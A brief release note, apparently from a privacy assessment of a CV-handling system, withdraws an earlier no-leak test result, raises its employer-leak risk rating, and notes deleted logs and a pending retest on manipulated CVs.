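> For release 2026-12.1, we have withdrawn the result "10,000 queries, no phone numbers" because none of those queries used a damaged file. We have raised our rating for the likelihood of a leak to an employer from low to medium. We do not know whether error messages leaked data before 1 November, because we had already deleted the logs from that period. We are carrying over the November results on manipulated CVs until the January retest.
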